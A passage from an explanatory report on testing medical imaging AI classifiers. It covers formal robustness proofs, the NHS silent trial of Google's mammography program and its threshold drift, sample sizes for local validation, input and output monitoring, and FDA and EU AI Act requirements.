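The structure of some programs can also help. Suppose a mammography program divides the image into patches, scores each one and reports the highest score. To prove that a cancer stays flagged, the verifier only needs to show that the patch with the tumour always scores above the threshold, because the highest score cannot be lower than that patch's score. Proving that a healthy breast stays unflagged takes much more work, because every patch has to stay below the threshold. With non-overlapping patches of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes about 280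 proofs per image.

Most proofs also leave out the software around the network. Before a score reaches the radiologist, a product may crop and rescale the image, normalise its brightness, average the scores of several networks and convert the result with a table. Some of these steps, such as averaging, are easy to include. If four networks have proved lower limits of 40, 30, 50 and 20 for the same cancer, their average score is at least 35. This bound is sound, but the true minimum may be higher because the four networks may reach their lowest scores at different exposures. Normalisation is harder because it divides by a standard deviation that changes with the image. An outside tester cannot include any step that the vendor keeps secret.

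Even the network file may differ from the one the verifier analysed, because manufacturers often round a network's weights to make it faster. Tumlin and colleagues added a method to NNV3 that covers every rounding of the weights within a limit. In one test on 100 images of digits, they allowed changes in one layer equivalent to rounding to 8 bits. An earlier method proved 13 classifications safe, and the new one proved 69. It does not yet cover the rounded arithmetic inside the network, and perturbing several layers at once makes the proof take much more computation.

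### When a grid does as well as a proof

When a change has one parameter, a tester can usually learn as much from running the network on a grid of closely spaced settings as from a proof, as Paterson and colleagues found for haze. If a brightness shift can only be a whole number of grey levels from −10 to +10, there are 21 possible images, and running the network on all of them covers every case. For whole-level shifts, such a grid would have taken less than a second to resolve any brightness run that DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's verifiers left undecided.

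When the setting varies continuously, a narrow failure can fall between two grid points. The tester can rule this out with a limit on how fast the margin changes. Suppose 201 brightness settings are 0.001 apart and the margin changes by at most 50 per unit of brightness. Every setting in the range is within 0.0005 of a grid point, so its margin is at most 0.025 lower than the margin at that point. If all 201 margins are above 0.025, these checks prove that no failure occurs anywhere in the range. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe verification methods based on this principle. Finding a valid limit requires analysing the network, and a loose limit requires an impractically fine grid.

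Testing a grid of parameter values becomes unworkable after a few parameters. With 200 values for each parameter and 100 images per second, two parameters take about seven minutes, three take 22 hours and four take six months. A third-order bias field that only multiplies the image has 16 coefficients, and a grid of ten values for each would need 10¹⁶ images, or about three million years. Testing only the two extremes of each coefficient would take 11 minutes but could miss a failure in between. Including an additive field brings the total to 32 coefficients and the grid to 10³² images. A verifier calculates with ranges of values, so it can cover all the coefficients together. Henriksen and Lomuscio's brain MRI proofs covered 16 at once.

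In practice, a tester would use a worst-case search for a bias field instead of a grid. Such searches work on large networks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that their program finds the most harmful geometric change for ResNet-50, a large classifier of everyday photographs, in a few seconds on average. They examined 18 classifiers, including vision transformers.

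In the 2026 verification competition, the full verifier α,β-CROWN found at least 175 failures that the deliberately basic tool SuperSimple missed, although SuperSimple ran on less powerful hardware. α,β-CROWN also proved more than three times as many properties as SuperSimple, and a search alone cannot prove any.

Formal methods also require the tester to write the requirement down. Before running a verifier, a team must set limits for every input and define failure precisely, which includes deciding how much brightness may vary and which wrong diagnoses are dangerous. A team can test a classifier on a folder of altered images without making these decisions. Once the limits are written down, doctors and physicists can object to a specific number, such as a limit that allows too little unevenness in the bias field, before anyone relies on the result. The team could write the same specification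 and test it only by sampling, so this benefit does not depend on completing a proof and is available even for networks far too large to verify.

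## Accepting a tool and watching it in use

A hospital cannot be sure from manufacturers' tests and proofs about archived images how a classifier will score patients scanned on its own machines. The most direct way to find out is a silent trial, in which the classifier reads every new examination but nobody treating the patients sees the results. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) sets out a framework for radiology departments that starts with a test on the hospital's own stored data, followed by a limited trial, full use and continued monitoring.

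### The NHS trial of Google's mammography program

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran Google's program on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The program flagged 54.1 per cent of the cancers, while the first human reader had flagged 43.7 per cent. Specificity was 94.3 per cent for the program and 95.2 per cent for the reader. The sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including 789 found only at the next screening round. For cancers found at the original screening, the program's sensitivity was 91.3 per cent.

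The program then ran silently at 12 London sites in two of the five services between November 2023 and February 2024. Of 10,878 examinations, 9,266 remained after exclusions for reasons such as breast implants or missing views. The researchers had used older images to choose a threshold for each service. After about two weeks, they found that the program was flagging far more women than intended, so they raised both thresholds.

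| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Program, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The program had flagged 6.5 per cent of the stored mammograms. The researchers wanted its rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points.

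The program separated cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both parts of the study, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. The extra flags would also have created work, because a panel reviews cases on which two readers disagree. Even at the intended thresholds, using the program as second reader in a simulation on the stored mammograms raised panel readings from 7,740 to 12,408.

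Kelly and colleagues believe that several things changed in the roughly eight years between the older images and the trial. The services had introduced a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, human readers had become more specific, and the mix of cases was different. The study did not separate these causes, but the evidence is strongest for the machine. Among the stored mammograms, the program had flagged 10.9 per cent of the 4,692 from the newer model, which is close to the London rates, and 6.3 per cent of those from the older Lorad Selenia. More specific readers would widen the gap between reader and program but could not raise the program's rate. The only difference in case mix that the researchers specify, a higher share of cancers in the second period, came after the program's rate had risen.

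Both models are made by Hologic, and the researchers found that the program performed about the same across manufacturers. A buyer should therefore ask for results by machine model and software version.

### How many cancers a local test needs

If a site tests the program on 50 cancers and it flags 45, the estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. At 5 cancers per 1,000 screening examinations, the site needs 10,000 examinations to collect 50 cancers.

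If the site requires evidence that sensitivity exceeds 80 per cent, flagging 45 of 50 cancers is not enough. With 46, the confidence interval starts at 80.8 per cent and the program passes. But a program with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent would flag 46 or more only 43 per cent of the time, so a test of this size would reject it more often than not.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each group of interest. They say this means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which seems too few because their own study had 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the site would need about 20,000 to 26,000.

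Specificity is much easier to measure because nearly all the women are free of cancer. With 10,000 examinations, a specificity of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, and even 500 examinations give a margin of 2.6 points. A silent trial of a few weeks can therefore show that a program flags too many women, but not that it finds enough cancers.

A site can collect cancers faster from its archive, but older images may come from machines or software the site no longer uses, as happened with the London thresholds. The main result should include only cancers imaged with the site's current machines and software.

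### What smaller sites can do

Sites with the same machine model and software version can pool their cancer cases. Five sites with 2,000 examinations each would have about 50 cases between them. But the pooled result can hide a problem at one site. If sensitivity is 90 per cent at four sites and 60 per cent at the fifth, the pooled figure is 84 per cent, which may look acceptable. The sites should therefore compare their score distributions before pooling, which they can do without waiting for diagnoses.

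A phantom lets a site test a change of settings without patients. Scores from Alström and colleagues' repeated phantom exposures suggest a standard deviation of about 10 points. If that is typical, the site needs about 16 exposures before the change and 16 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 10 points.

Tracking scores takes the least effort. Suppose a program normally flags 6.5 per cent of women and a site screens 200 a week. In four weeks, the program should flag about 52 of 800 women, and chance alone will rarely take the number below 31 or above 73. If the rate rose to 10.9 per cent, as on the newer Hologic machine, the expected number would be 87, and the site would probably notice. The site would usually miss the same rise in a single week's figures, because about 22 flagged women out of 200 is within the range expected from chance at the normal rate.

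Missed cancers barely change the overall distribution of scores. Among 800 women, about four have cancer. If all four scores fell below the threshold, the number flagged would drop from 52 to 48, which is well within normal variation. The site should therefore also record the program's score for every cancer that radiologists find. A gap as large as the one between machines in the Swiss screening study would show up after a few cases.

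A site can set a stop rule for this record before the program goes into use, such as suspending the program if it misses four or more cancers in any successive group of ten. A program with a sensitivity of 90 per cent would trigger this rule in only about 1 group in 80. One that missed 12 of every 33 cancers, as the Swiss program did on Philips images, would trigger it in about half of all groups. At 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, each group takes 2,000 examinations to fill. The rule works only if radiologists read every case themselves, because otherwise many missed cancers would remain unknown until they caused symptoms.

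A buyer or regulator can ask for several kinds of evidence:

| Request | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's results by machine model and software version | Whether anyone has tested the program on this equipment | Performance on local patients |
| Test on the site's archived images | Sensitivity, if there are enough cancers | The effect of later changes to the equipment |
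| Silent trial | Share of patients flagged, rejected images, faults in data transfer | Sensitivity, if the trial is short; how doctors respond to the results |
| Phantom exposures | Whether a change of settings moves the score | The size of the effect in patients |
| Robustness certificates | That the result for each tested image stays acceptable under every listed change | New patients, and changes that are not on the list |

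### Monitoring outputs and inputs

In *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021) observed that developers of imaging AI rarely provided ways to monitor performance when equipment or protocols changed. Monitoring has since become more common, but most of it tracks the program's outputs. In *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Fornell describes Assess-AI, the College's registry, which collects AI results, anonymised radiology reports and image data so that each practice can see how well a program is working over time.

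Output monitoring can detect a change in performance, but the cause may be the patients, the machines or the readers. In the London trial, the share of women flagged revealed a problem within two weeks, but the researchers could only suggest causes. Input monitoring checks whether the images still resemble those on which the program passed its test. It needs no diagnosis or radiology report, so it can raise an alarm on the day an engineer changes a setting.

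The simplest input check reads the file header, which records details such as the machine and its settings, but the header may omit an important change. Soliman compared one header field, the kernel label, with four properties measured in small patches of tissue: noise, edge sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The four properties distinguished classical from iterative phantom scans with the same kernel label, with an AUC of 0.995. The AUC was 0.91 when the iterative method was at its weakest tested setting.

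On real CT scans, the four properties distinguished soft from sharp kernels with an AUC of about 0.95. This is weaker evidence against relying on headers, because a correctly completed header should distinguish the two kernels by name (B30f and B80f). Soliman also tested only one header field, so another field might have identified the iterative method. A site can monitor both headers and pixels with little effort, using the headers to detect recorded changes and the pixels to detect unrecorded ones.

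Input monitoring will also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as the dose changes that barely affected one network's outputs in the phantom study by Martín Asiain and colleagues. An input alarm is therefore a reason to test the program, but not by itself a reason to stop using it.

It is also uncertain how well the pixel check works across manufacturers, because Soliman leaves that test of the four pixel properties to future work. Soliman did run the test on a nodule detector's internal values. A classifier trained on values from three makes of scanner recognised soft and sharp kernels on the fourth with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98, but a hospital usually can't see a commercial program's internal values.

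### Changes that call for a new test

A site should repeat at least part of its test after any change that could affect the image or the score. Such changes include a new machine, a different dose level or reconstruction kernel, a scanner software update, a new version of the network and a new threshold.

A new version of the network is the easiest change to test. The site keeps a fixed set of its own images with known diagnoses, runs the old and new versions on it and examines every case in which their decisions differ. The set should include as many cancers as possible. If the new version flags all 50 cancers that the old one flagged, the site can be 95 per cent confident only that the new version misses no more than 5.8 per cent of the cancers that the old one flags.

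Stored processed images cannot show how a scanner software update affects the classifier, because the old software produced them. If the site has kept raw images, it can process them with both versions and compare the classifier's scores. Otherwise, it can image a phantom before and after the update. Once the update is installed, the site can also compare new patients' scores with those from the months before.

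Changing the network's weights invalidates every formal proof. After a scanner update, the existing proofs are still correct, but new images may differ from the old ones in ways that the perturbation sets do not cover. The tester then has to measure the ranges again and may have to rerun the verifier.

Kelly and colleagues expect moving a threshold to be enough to correct for moderate shifts, but they warn that a substantial change in how images are acquired may require retraining.

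### What the rules require

Neither American nor European rules require manufacturers to prove a classifier's robustness formally. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these programs as medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get updates approved in advance by submitting a plan. The plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition says that changes made according to an approved plan need no new submission, but significant departures from it probably do. It also recommends a label warning users that updates may alter the program's performance, inputs or use. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may choose another approach that meets the law.

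A hospital may therefore receive a new version that the FDA has not reviewed separately, which is another reason to keep a fixed set of test images. In January 2025, the FDA also issued a broader draft document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers the whole life of a device. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA had made the final version a priority for the next 12 months.

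Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to perform consistently throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It does not prescribe formal methods. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, and the law firm CMS confirms that this date applies to medical devices. Until then, a classifier has to meet only the ordinary rules for medical devices.

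Even after that date, a system already on the market will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so many existing products may remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include tools for some public screening programmes, have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not they change. The dates and duties could also change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the medical device rules and the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies.

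The most practical recommendations for hospitals are in the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College approved in May 2026. It recommends that a practice test each program on local data, agree on acceptable results beforehand, record the version in use and monitor performance. It also recommends that manufacturers notify customers before installing a new version. The document is not a legal standard of care, and it does not mention formal verification. The College's announcement also advises practices to define stop rules, but the practice parameter does not mention them.

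The practice parameter excludes AI that works only inside a scanner, such as software that reconstructs CT images. But an update to that software can change the images a classifier receives, so a hospital should include such updates in its own list of changes that require a new test.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding, so a hospital that wants formal evidence will usually have to ask for it in the purchase contract. The contract should specify the perturbation sets, the dangerous misdiagnoses and the number of cancers to test, and require new certificates whenever the manufacturer changes the network.
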